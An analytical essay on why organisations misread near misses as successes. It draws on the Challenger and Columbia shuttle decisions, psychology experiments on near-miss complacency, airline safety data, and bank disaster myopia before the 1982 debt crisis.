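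The warning was mostly lost within hours. Thiokol had muted its line during the break, so Marshall's managers did not hear the engineers object. At Kennedy, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz, telling them he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich and told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained the omission by saying that the launch broke no launch rule and that his level of management had resolved the matter.

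At 5 a.m. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the cold but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. He also saw a fax signed by Kilminster. Lucas did not pass this on to Aldrich or Moore, because Reinartz reported to Aldrich and Lucas did not. At 9 a.m. the senior managers met and discussed ice on the launch pad. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m., when the air temperature was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine.

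### What the charts left out

Thiokol's charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F, and for four motors it had fired on the ground. Both flights had blow-by, so the charts showed trouble at both ends of the range. The commission found that people who looked at all the damaged flights but no others would also have seen no pattern. The damaged flights don't show how many flights at the same temperatures came back undamaged. People needed to include the undamaged flights to see that damage was far more common on cold launches.

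In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated what this history had implied for Challenger. They applied logistic regression to data from 23 earlier launches to estimate how the chance of failure changed with temperature. At 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch, they put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%, which is still an alarming risk for a mild day. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. If the true risk on January 28 was near 13%, Challenger was likely to survive, and NASA would then have had a much colder flight to cite as experience. The University of Waterloo has used the case to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

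Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers, arguing that they had the right theory but never plotted damage against temperature for every flight. He argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing such a plot. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them, among other data, in September 1985 and received nothing. Air temperatures would not have been enough. On 51-C the air was 64°F at launch, but the rings were 11 degrees colder because the shuttle had stood through several freezing days. They say Tufte's plot mixes air and ring temperatures.

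They also say that Tufte plotted the wrong kind of damage. His score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, while the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The soot on 51-C was jet black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, while the soot on 61-A was light gray and covered 30 to 40 degrees. The engineers therefore saw 61-A as the milder end of a trend they expected from their tests of cold rubber, but NASA's managers treated it as a counterexample.

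The reply successfully defends what the engineers could show that night, though it makes small errors of its own, such as assigning the deep erosion of flight 51-B to 61-A. It does not clear Thiokol and NASA as organizations. NASA could have supplied the launch temperatures at any time that year, and the commission faulted both organizations for never doing the analysis. Robison and colleagues also concede that two flights made a weak basis for a general rule. They argue from caution that engineers who do not understand a fault should not go further outside the conditions they have flown in. Tufte's confidence that one chart would have stopped the launch is hard to share, because headquarters had seen the damage history in August and kept flying.

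### Rival explanations of the launch

The commission blamed a flawed decision process. It concluded that the officials in charge did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' opposition, and that they would very probably have delayed the launch if they had known. This explanation best fits the events after the teleconference. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had seen the 53°F recommendation. Such statements are easier to make after an accident, but there is no good reason to think that Aldrich would have ignored a contractor's advice not to fly. The explanation fits Mulloy, Hardy and Reinartz less well, because they had heard the technical case and still thought it weak.

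Boisjoly and McDonald's account, in which managers overrode engineers, best fits the half-hour break in Utah. The engineers learned nothing new during the break, and Boisjoly recalled none of them speaking in favor of a launch. The managers' motive is less clear. The commission found that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer." But Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed. Boisjoly's memos are mixed evidence. In July 1985 he warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor, but in October he complained that Thiokol's upper management seemed to think the contract was "ours for sure."

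Schedule pressure is the most popular explanation for the decision to launch, but the least well supported for the night before the launch. Commentators have speculated that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for the president's State of the Union address on the evening of the launch, but Aerossurance notes that nobody proved it. Hardy said that no one in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. He had a point about one delay, but a rule against flying below 53°F could have disrupted launches for the rest of the winter. That worry was behind Mulloy's remark about April. Schedule also mattered in August 1985, when stopping to redesign the joint would have grounded the shuttle for about two years, according to Robison and colleagues.

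Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, asks why managers went ahead when they had the information and had heard the warning. Her answer is strongest on their reaction to Thiokol's case against launching. The managers were used to numbers, which Boisjoly did not have, and Thiokol was relying on data it had already used to support earlier launches. Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, reports Vaughan's view that too few working engineers testified to the commission, which made it easier to see the managers as rule breakers. Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about the warning, which also fits Vaughan's account because Mulloy believed he was following procedure. Aldrich, however, said the program's rules required critical problems to be reported to him.

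Her account is harder to reconcile with the reversed burden of proof, because a culture that normally demanded evidence of safety should have favored Thiokol's first recommendation. It is also hard to reconcile with Boisjoly's reports that managers deliberately softened or withheld results. Normalization of deviance explains why flying with damaged seals seemed reasonable by January 1986, but it does not excuse the call to Aldrich about parachutes or the way the executives treated their engineers' advice.

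### Columbia as a test

The loss of Columbia in 2003 involved different leaders and a different fault, so it helps show which of these causes were organizational. The shuttle was not designed to withstand foam strikes, but after many flights had survived them, NASA came to treat the damage as something for crews to repair before the next launch. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing that the foam had hit, and managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove there was a danger before they could get the pictures they needed to prove it. The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, which makes it hard to attribute the 1986 decision to the personalities of Mulloy or Mason.

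*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's conclusion that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam." The board listed schedule pressure and years of tight budgets among the causes. The Associated Press' *NASA culture at fault* reported the board's finding that NASA's attitude to safety had improved little since 1986, and its warning that without change "the scene is set for another accident." According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the accident with Challenger, so that comparison is not fully independent of her interpretation. The foam's changed status and the refused pictures do not depend on it.

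After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for almost three years and redesigned the joint, which caused no further accident before the program ended in 2011. The changes to the organization were less durable. In 1996, seven years before the Columbia accident, Vaughan wrote that NASA was again under the economic strain of the mid-1980s and that few of the leaders who had lived through Challenger were still there.

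## Why a lucky escape is read as a success

Most shuttles that flew with eroded O-rings or foam damage returned safely, and NASA counted those flights as successes. Pressure from schedules, budgets and superiors explains part of this. Tinsley accepts that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes why organizations learn nothing from a near miss, but she thinks more basic psychological factors also contribute. Researchers can test this by asking people who face no organizational pressure, such as a launch date, to judge a near miss.

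In a 2008 study by Dillon and Tinsley, students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a mission that ended in success, a near miss or a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so if participants had judged only the risks the manager took, a near miss should have counted against the manager almost as much as a failure. Instead, both the students and the NASA participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and the failed manager quite differently.

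This is a form of outcome bias. People judge an outcome as bad only when harm actually occurs, so they count a near miss as a good outcome. The lucky manager then has no reason to change anything, and the manager's superiors have no reason to investigate.

### Felt risk and calculated risk

Dillon and Tinsley next tested whether near misses also change what people do. They put participants in charge of a simulated rover whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone received the same data on failures, but one group also received a paragraph about near misses. Students played a version with payoffs, in which they entered the rover's operations day by day and saw estimates of wheel damage. Participants who knew about the near misses took more risk.

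People who knew about the near misses perceived less risk, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore found that Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability in proportion to new evidence, did not explain the result well. A person unsure of the odds could reasonably have lowered their estimate, since the survival of earlier rovers is some evidence that the wheels are sturdy.

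Dillon and Tinsley attribute this gap between calculated and felt risk to two ways of thinking. People calculate risk by applying rules to the statistics. Felt risk, the researchers suggest, comes from association, for example with an earlier occasion when nothing bad happened.

The evidence for this distinction is limited because people who have just read a probability may repeat it when a researcher asks, even if they have begun to doubt it. Repeating the number is therefore not strong evidence that they still believe it.

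In a later experiment, reported in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked people whether they would evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the statistical probability of damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect. This makes it less likely that participants used past escapes only to estimate odds that nobody had given them.

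In the same paper, people who knew of a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they were members of the general public or had a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) calls the second group experts, a stronger term than the researchers used. Dillon and colleagues think people mistake good fortune for resilience. For example, a house that escaped a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand is no stronger than before.

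In the later *Close encounters*, Dillon treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. She believes a near miss mainly affects how dangerous the event seems, not how likely people think it is. This blurs the original distinction between calculated and felt risk, because consequences are part of any risk calculation. Someone who concludes from a lucky escape that hurricanes do little damage has changed both their calculation of the risk and their feeling about it.

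Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes the risky choices to neglect of base rates, which are how often events generally happen. Four studies examined the idea that thinking about a case in concrete detail makes people give too much weight to that case and too little to the statistics. Dillon and Tinsley's participants seem to know the odds and feel safe anyway, whereas Kirshner argues that people do not use the odds properly in the first place. Both explanations predict the same choices after a near miss, so the choices alone cannot show which is right.

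### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did

Some near misses frighten people instead of reassuring them. Dillon and her coauthors call a near miss resilient when people see it as a disaster that did not happen, and vulnerable when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The labels describe how people interpret an event, so the same storm can be a resilient near miss to one household and a vulnerable one to the household next door.

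Tinsley and colleagues tested the distinction in scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants had varying expertise with these hazards. Across all groups and hazards, resilient near misses made people more likely to skip precautions, and vulnerable ones made them take more.

According to Dillon, how people interpret the event depends on whether it draws attention to harm. An escape with no damage makes the hazard seem milder, while signs of the harm it almost caused make people feel vulnerable.

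Visible harm can be a poor guide to how close a disaster was. Shuttle flight 51-B landed safely, and the only visible harm was some missing rubber, but Boisjoly took the flight as a warning of catastrophe.

In these experiments, the researchers decide that the escape was due to chance, so anyone who feels reassured by it is making a mistake. Engineers rarely know whether a real escape was due to chance. A backup may work because the design is sound or because of luck, and the damaged part may look the same either way. The experiments show that people are too easily reassured by escapes they should put down to luck, but not how often engineers are wrong to feel reassured by a real one.

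### Games with known odds

Experiments with repeated choices for money produce different results. Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, pooled seven experiments with 841 undergraduates in Australia and Britain. Each student chose a house on a map 400 times in a microworld, a simple simulated environment, earning points each round and a small cash bonus at the end.

The map had three villages. Houses in the safe village earned about 10 points a round. Houses in the two risky villages earned about 15, but players lost an average of 541 points in a disaster in one half of the game and 819 in the other. Average earnings were almost the same in all three villages with the smaller loss, but 25% lower in the risky villages than in the safe one with the larger loss. Players could see the odds on the screen throughout the game.

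Each house faced the same risk in both risky villages, but one village had rare disasters that hit nearly every house, while the other had frequent disasters that hit only a few. A near miss was a disaster in the player's village that missed the player's own house. Players suffered 1,611 direct hits over the seven experiments. The table gives the odds and the players' reactions, as Liang and colleagues reported them.

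| | Rare, large disasters | Frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster in each round | 1% | 10% |
| Houses hit in a disaster | 90% | 9% |
| Risk to each house in each round | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Players who left the village after their first direct hit | 52% | 28% |
| Rise in the share of players moving house after a direct hit | 53 percentage points | 45 percentage points |
| Rise in the share of players moving house after a near miss | 14 percentage points | 8 percentage points |

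Near misses made players slightly more likely to move, which is the opposite of the complacency in the rover and insurance experiments. Direct hits had an effect roughly four to six times as large. Disasters in a different village had no reliable effect, so surprise alone does not explain why players moved.

This caution was weaker than it looks. The measure counts any change of house, so it includes any player who responded to a near miss by moving within the same village, where the risk was exactly the same. Even after their first direct hit, when 70% of players moved, only about 27% went to the safe village. Others moved within their village or to the other risky one. One round later, the share of players moving fell to 25%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have been trying to guess where the next disaster would strike, although the disasters followed no pattern.

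A near miss also meant something different in each village. Where disasters were small, about nine houses in ten escaped each one, so survival was the usual result. These escapes made up 91% of all near misses. Only one house in ten escaped where disasters were large, so survivors there had been very lucky. Players reacted more strongly to those escapes, as one would expect if obvious danger makes people careful. But the estimate is based on few events, and the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 26 percentage points.

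The difference between the two villages may matter more for organizations than the near misses do. After their first direct hit, 72% of players in the village with frequent small disasters stayed there, compared with 48% in the village with rare large ones. Those who stayed among the small disasters also decided more quickly. Nearly a third of all players were hit at least three times, and only about a fifth of this group moved to the safe village after any one hit. People seem to get used to frequent small losses, even when the total risk is the same. Staying was not always a mistake, because in the half of the game where all the villages paid the same on average, a player who did not mind risk had no reason to leave.

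Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, had 160 people play for real money on a roulette wheel with 18 fields. One field cost an uninsured player 18 units of the experiment's currency, so insurance was worth 1 unit (18 × 1/18). A near-loss was a spin that stopped right next to the losing field. Players learned nothing new from it, because the chance of losing on the next spin was still 1 in 18.

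Near-losses made no significant difference to what players privately said insurance was worth to them. When players traded insurance with one another, buyers became more cautious after a near-loss, offering about 0.26 units more on an average bid of about 2.2. Heinrich and colleagues think traders were responding partly to what they expected other traders to do. Seeing other players' valuations may also have been enough to raise bids, because bids rose about as much in a third condition, where players saw each other's valuations but did not trade.

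The lack of an effect in the private condition is not strong evidence against Dillon and Tinsley. That condition included only 32 people, and players in the experiment saw an average of two near-losses each, so a modest effect in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

Heinrich and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wu and others, published in 2017. Players became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just after, although the distance from a loss was the same. Perhaps a wheel approaching the losing field feels like a loss about to happen, while one that has just passed it feels like a loss avoided. The near-losses that Heinrich and colleagues studied happened to be the kind that made Wu's players more cautious.

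### Why the two lines of research differ

Visible harm is probably the most important difference. In the microworld, players saw their neighbors' houses turn black, and a disaster that destroys the house next door is easy to see as one that almost happened. The rover and insurance experiments mostly told people about escapes. If this difference explains the results, Liang and colleagues' findings count against the simpler claim that near misses generally make people complacent, but not against the later research on resilient and vulnerable near misses. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same players near misses with and without visible damage.

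Dillon and Tinsley compared people who knew about past escapes with people who did not, while Liang and colleagues compared the same people's behavior just before and just after an escape. A person could be startled by a near miss for a moment and still, some weeks later, be less worried than someone who never had one.

A driving simulator study by the Polish psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss*, offers another example of how brief such reactions can be. In busy city traffic, drivers who had just had a near miss were almost three times as likely to crash in the next dangerous situation as drivers who had not. This result concerns how well people drive when shaken, and is little evidence of how much risk they would choose to take the next day.

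The burden of a precaution also matters, since people may take an easy one after a scare and still find reasons to avoid a burdensome one. Moving house in the microworld took between 1.7 and 8.9 points, less than a risky house earned in one ordinary round. Flood insurance costs real households far more, and grounding the shuttle to redesign the joint would have stopped NASA's flights for about two years.

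Heinrich and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used hypothetical scenarios, while their own players could lose money. This criticism is fair for the insurance and evacuation studies but weaker for the rover experiments, since students played one version for payoffs. The games are also limited, because the players knew the exact odds. Outside a game, people usually have to infer the odds from past events, so a harmless outcome can mislead them much more.

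### What happened outside the laboratory

Evidence about real households is mixed. In 1996 some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran followed the same year. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, as the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. But Heinrich and colleagues cite field data published by Howard Kunreuther and others in 1978, which suggested that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse.

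*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural science students in Ireland, suggests the opposite of the insurance data. The 106 students who had a close call in the past year reported a higher sense of risk than the others. But students who work on more dangerous farms will have both more close calls and more reason to worry, so the close calls may not have caused the worry.

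Airlines provide better evidence about organizations. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analyzed data on American carriers from 1990 to 2007, using a statistical method for counts of events that allowed for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines learned from their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not from near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

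Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines could learn from a near miss only if it fit a recognized category and people knew that this category had caused accidents before. They therefore tended to miss dangers that had not yet caused an accident.

Treating a lucky escape as a success can lead to an accident, as happened at Burbank, California, on March 5, 2000. The pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 came in steeply and fast, a kind of approach that had worked before. The Boeing 737 ran off the end of a fairly short runway, broke through a 14-foot metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Madsen and his coauthors describe this kind of approach as normalization of deviance, using the term loosely to mean a risky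 habit that became common.

A less troubling interpretation of the airline results is that some incidents looked harmless because they were, so airlines lost nothing by not learning from them. Calling the lack of improvement a failure requires evidence that the incidents airlines did not learn from carried information about later accidents. The Burbank crash is one such case, but the researchers chose it knowing the outcome. The evidence that airlines learned from obvious near misses is easier to interpret, and it counts against any general claim that organizations ignore their lucky escapes.

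Harmless-looking cases can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four airports, during which no aircraft collided while taxiing. Aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta, 8 times at New York's Kennedy airport, 6 times at Minneapolis–St. Paul and 5 times at Memphis. Madsen and his coauthors ask whether Atlanta was more dangerous or its staff were better at handling aircraft close together.

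The comparison changes when close calls are measured against the number of encounters between aircraft. Atlanta had about 8 close calls per 100,000 encounters, Minneapolis about 9, and Memphis about 30. In Georgetown's account, Atlanta's rate is 31% higher than Minneapolis's, which does not match the counts given there. Even with correct rates, the researchers could not answer their question, because a high rate of close calls without a collision could come from skill or luck.

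Dillon, Madsen and Edward Rogers, the chief knowledge officer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, also studied when NASA recognizes a near miss, by examining in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. According to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA was more likely to recognize an anomaly as a near miss when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. Columbia launched at a time when NASA was reporting few near misses.

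An important mission may get more reports simply because more people are watching it or because it is more complicated. Even so, the NASA study adds to the rover experiments. Madsen told ScienceBlog that people tend to "over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened," and the study suggests that how much they do this depends on what their leaders appear to value, so training might help.

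### How far the experiments apply to expert organizations

Expertise does not seem to stop individuals from reading a lucky escape as a success. NASA staff rated the lucky manager much as students did, and people with a specific interest in risk cut back on flood insurance like everyone else. The findings of the scenario experiments therefore do not seem limited to inexperienced students.

The larger gap is between a person reading a scenario and an organization deciding what to do. Thiokol's engineers had the burned rings in front of them, months to run tests and colleagues to argue with. Some of this should make people less likely to mistake luck for safety. But the engineers lacked the clear statement of the odds, or of the part chance had played, that participants in the experiments received. Nobody could tell them whether flight 51-C had survived because the joint was strong enough or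 because of luck. The experiments make it plausible that this uncertainty would push people toward feeling safe, but they don't measure how strong the effect would be in an organization that tests its hardware and reviews every flight.

Most of the evidence for complacency also comes from one group of researchers, although Heinrich and colleagues cite a separate scenario study of cyberattacks with similar results. Two early microworld experiments on a related effect suggested that people took more risks when they could see disasters in every village. Liang and colleagues report that a registered replication, with 242 students and a design fixed in advance, did not find the predicted increase. The complacency effect has appeared in more settings than this related effect, so it deserves more confidence, but its size remains uncertain.

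The biggest unknown is how groups interpret near misses. Dillon asks what happens when some members of a group have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one, but leaves the question to future research. Boisjoly and Mulloy disagreed in roughly this way the night before the Challenger launch. The scenario experiments can help explain why each man found his own interpretation natural, but not why Mulloy's prevailed.

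## How banks forget crises and overlook new signs

Bankers who lent to developing countries in the 1970s had no recent damage to examine, unlike Boisjoly and Mulloy, who argued about burned rings they had both seen. Foreign governments had last defaulted in large numbers in the 1930s, and most of the bankers who remembered those defaults had left the business. Guttentag and Herring used disaster myopia to explain how lenders behave after a long calm and why they do so little when new warnings appear.

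### Why experience teaches bankers so little

Guttentag and Herring begin with an old distinction in economics between pure risk, where people know exactly how likely an event is, and pure uncertainty, where they have no idea. People can get closer to knowing the odds by watching an event happen many times while its causes stay the same, or by understanding the mechanism behind it. For example, anyone who understands a fair coin knows the chance of heads without tossing it. Economic shocks are too rare, and their causes change too much, for people to learn the odds by observation, and nobody understands an economy well enough to work them out from the mechanism.

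Bankers still have to estimate the chance of a crisis to decide how much to lend. Guttentag and Herring think they use the availability heuristic, judging how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples. This often works because frequent events are easier to recall than rare ones, but memories of a crisis fade even when another is just as likely. Under the threshold heuristic, managers ignore dangers whose estimated probability falls below some level. This is usually a sensible way to save their limited attention, but it goes wrong here because the estimate has fallen only with the passage of time.

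Suppose, as a made-up example, that the true chance of a shock is a steady 4% a year. Bankers put it at 8% just after a crisis, halve their estimate every five years and ignore anything below 1%. They are too cautious for the first five years and too bold after that. After 15 years they stop considering the shock at all, although the danger has not changed. There is about a 54% chance that no shock happens in those 15 years, so bankers who make this mistake will look right more often than not.

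As the last crisis recedes, a bank lends more to borrowers whom a shock would ruin, and it holds less capital to absorb losses. A shock it could have survived soon after the crisis could now bankrupt it. If most banks do this, bankers feel safest when the whole system is least able to withstand a shock. Competition, pay and the hope of a government rescue all encourage banks to take these risks.

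Cornand and Gimet (2011), in *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, adapt a diagram from Herring's later work in which the perceived probability of a crisis jumps above the true probability right after a crisis and then sinks below it. Overestimating the danger soon after a disaster is therefore consistent with disaster myopia. A falling estimate does not prove disaster myopia, because a careful statistician would also lower an estimate after many quiet years.

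### Lending to developing countries before August 1982

The danger in foreign lending was a transfer shock, Guttentag and Herring's term for borrowers becoming unable or unwilling to convert local money into the currency they owe. A Mexican company could be profitable in pesos and still default on a dollar loan because Mexico had run out of dollars. Everyone in a country who had borrowed in dollars could default at once. American law limited how much a national bank could lend to any one borrower, but regulators generally counted each company or public agency abroad as a separate borrower. The law therefore did not limit a bank's total lending to a country.

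Lenders had seen long calm periods end suddenly before. Between 1920 and 1930, none of the foreign bonds sold in the United States had a major default, and only two of some 800 issues had any interruption of payments. By 1937, 84% of the bonds issued in that period were at least partly in default. An investor who judged foreign bonds by their record up to 1930 would have thought them almost riskless.

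Centuries earlier, the Medici bank banned its branches from lending to rulers because three great Florentine banks had collapsed after Edward III of England defaulted in the 14th century. The Medici then made exceptions, and defaults by Edward IV and Charles the Bold contributed to their bank's decline. Guttentag and Herring point out that most rulers repaid their debts while the debts were small, often with newly borrowed money. Their good repayment records came partly from the growing debt that would later make default tempting.

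In the 1970s, higher oil prices left oil exporters with money to deposit and many Latin American countries with deficits to finance. Encouraged by the US government, large American banks took the deposits and lent to the countries with deficits. Sims and Romero report in *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s* that the region's debt grew from $29 billion at the end of 1970 to $159 billion at the end of 1978 and $327 billion by 1982.

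The loans performed well for years. Citibank's losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans, compared with 0.70% of its domestic loans. Bankers could also dismiss the 1930s because the world now had the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in difficulty. This was a fair reason to think the old odds were out of date, but not a basis for estimating the new ones. Banks also routinely made loans without adequate figures for a country's total foreign debt, and they underestimated the chance that several countries would get into trouble at the same time.

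Senior managers believed they could get out in time. Citibank said in its 1981 annual report that shorter loans reduced the risk of lending to a country, because the bank could adjust as conditions changed. One well-informed bank may be able to get out this way, but the banks cannot all do so together, because no country can repay everyone at once. Banks also strayed far from their own plans. In early 1982 a large Japanese bank told Guttentag and Herring that it had set its highest lending limits for the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland, but its largest exposures were to Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada.

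The size of a loan does not by itself show that a bank misjudged the risk, because risk also depends on how likely the borrower is to default. In December 1982, four months after the debt crisis began, nine major American banks had claims on Brazil equal to 48.8% of their capital and on Mexico equal to 45.2%. Eight of the ten largest American banks disclosed loans to five troubled countries that together exceeded their shareholders' equity, and at three of them the loans were more than twice the equity. But the nine banks' claims on Japan were even larger, at 73.3% of capital, and nobody considers those reckless.

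Loan prices are better evidence of what bankers believed. Lenders charge a spread, extra interest above the market rate, partly to cover the risk of default. The economist Sebastian Edwards used loan spreads from 1976 to 1980 to estimate how likely lenders thought five Latin American countries were to default. Over that period, the estimated probability fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil and rose significantly only for Venezuela. All five countries had trouble paying in the 1980s.

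Guttentag and Herring think the true danger was probably growing during those years. Debts were rising, and banks adjusted the interest on most loans every three to six months, so higher world interest rates raised many countries' payments at the same time. Their case is plausible but not conclusive, because new banks were competing hard for this business and some lenders may have charged less than they thought the risk warranted.

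### Warnings that came after the loans

Bankers received clear warnings before the crisis. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, publicly criticized them in 1977 for taking excessive risks in the developing world. Guttentag and Herring wrote in May 1980 that a shock seemed to have become more likely. In June 1981 they argued in a banking magazine that a global debt crisis was looming, and Jack Guenther, a senior vice president of Citibank, argued that it was not. Latin America's debt still roughly doubled between the end of 1978 and 1982.

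Guttentag and Herring suggested that better information could correct disaster myopia, but they doubted it would do much once a bank had lent a great deal. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, which they described as a mental mechanism that protects people's self-esteem when new information casts doubt on a past decision. People may ignore the information, reject it, or change some other belief so that the decision still looks right. A banker with few loans to Mexico could accept bad news about the country fairly easily, but one who had lent it almost half the bank's capital would also have to accept having made a terrible mistake.

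Their main evidence is that banks sped up their lending just before the trouble started. According to an IMF report, this happened in every developing country without oil exports that restructured its bank debt, or was doing so, between 1978 and the third quarter of 1983. Much of the increase came from new short-term loans. Some of the money financed capital flight, as residents who had lost confidence in their governments moved their savings abroad. The major international banks should have noticed this, because residents were depositing some of those savings with them.

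However, Guttentag and Herring describe another reason to keep lending, which they compare to quicksand. A bank may lend more to a struggling borrower to protect its earlier loans, because its managers worry more about an immediate loss than a larger one that may never happen. They can do this while fully aware of the danger. Sims and Romero report that around 1981, as the world economy entered a recession, banks began to shorten repayment periods and charge higher rates, which suggests that at least some lenders had noticed the risk. Cognitive dissonance may explain much of the delay, but the lending figures are not enough to distinguish it from a deliberate attempt to keep borrowers afloat.

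In August 1982 Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, told American officials and the IMF that Mexico could no longer service its $80 billion debt. Twenty-seven countries eventually rescheduled their debts. American regulators let banks put off recording their losses, because recording them in full might have made the banks look insolvent. Citibank was the first to set aside a large sum, $3.3 billion in 1987. Private lenders forgave about a third of the outstanding debt between 1989 and 1994. The delay in recording losses after 1982 was a policy choice and is poor evidence of myopia, because everyone knew by then that the loans were in trouble.

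To avoid being accused of hindsight, Guttentag and Herring also examined a danger that had not yet caused a crisis. Large American banks had come to depend on short-term borrowing that they had to keep renewing, much of it from other banks. Lenders who lost confidence could cut off this money within days. In March 1984 Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, was financing 82.5% of its long-term assets with such borrowing. On May 8 a rumor spread that the bank was about to go bankrupt, and foreign banks rushed to withdraw their money. Nine days later the government guaranteed all its creditors, but the run continued.

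Franklin National, First Pennsylvania and SeaFirst had suffered similar runs within the previous decade, as had Continental itself in 1982. These were warning incidents for every bank that borrowed in the same way. Yet the largest banks reduced their dependence on such funding by less than a tenth between 1981 and 1984. Guttentag and Herring explain that the earlier runs had not seriously spread to other banks, so managers still thought the profits outweighed the danger. In Dillon's terms, they treated each run as a disaster that did not happen. Guttentag and Herring predicted that little would change without a major shock. In 2007 and 2008, short-term funding dried up across the financial system.

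### Testing a hypothesis that nobody can prove

Guttentag and Herring admit that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia, even after a shock. If researchers could prove that a bank had taken too much risk, myopia would still be only one possible reason.

Researchers can test the disaster myopia hypothesis without knowing the true probability of a shock. They can check whether banks take more risk as a crisis recedes, or whether the banks that suffered most in one crisis are more careful before the next. The results can make the hypothesis more or less believable, but they cannot show that a particular bank was myopic.

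Andrew Haldane, then an official at the Bank of England, noted in 2009 that the last three systemic crises had begun in 1987, 1998 and 2007. He suggested that risk managers might stop worrying after ten years, though three dates are too few to establish that. His evidence about banks' risk models is more convincing. The models relied heavily on data from the unusually calm decade before 2007. Haldane estimated that insurance priced using this data would have been about 45% too cheap if it covered a fall in British share prices, and nearly 90% too cheap if it paid out only when prices fell by more than half. A model that uses only recent data has the same flaw as the availability heuristic, even if everyone in the bank remembers the last crash.

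Cornand and Gimet looked for disaster myopia in the accounts of 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They divided each bank's liquid assets, which it could sell quickly, by its liabilities other than short-term funding. They treated a higher ratio as riskier, reasoning that such a bank had relatively little long-term funding. A bank's ratio in one year strongly predicted its ratio the next, and in some of their estimates it was higher when economies were growing and markets were calm. They also found a break in 2007 and concluded that banks had been myopic.

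This is weak evidence for disaster myopia. The ratio also rises when a bank holds more cash, which makes it safer. Most banks' balance sheets change slowly, so one year would be expected to resemble the next. Cornand and Gimet illustrate the break by noting that a higher ratio in 2006 went with a lower one in 2009. But in the first regression that includes 2005, the coefficients are –0.12 for 2006 and 0.14 for 2005, which nearly cancel out. The data also cover only one crisis and don't measure what bankers believed.

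### Whether painful crises make banks careful

The 1998 crisis allows a better test because it hurt some American banks much more than others and a worse crisis followed nine years later. Russia defaulted in August 1998, investors around the world sold risky assets, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its capital in a month. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in 50 years. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) asked whether the banks that suffered most had learned from it. If they had, they should have done better than other banks in the next crisis, but they should have done worse again if their losses came from a way of doing business that they never changed.

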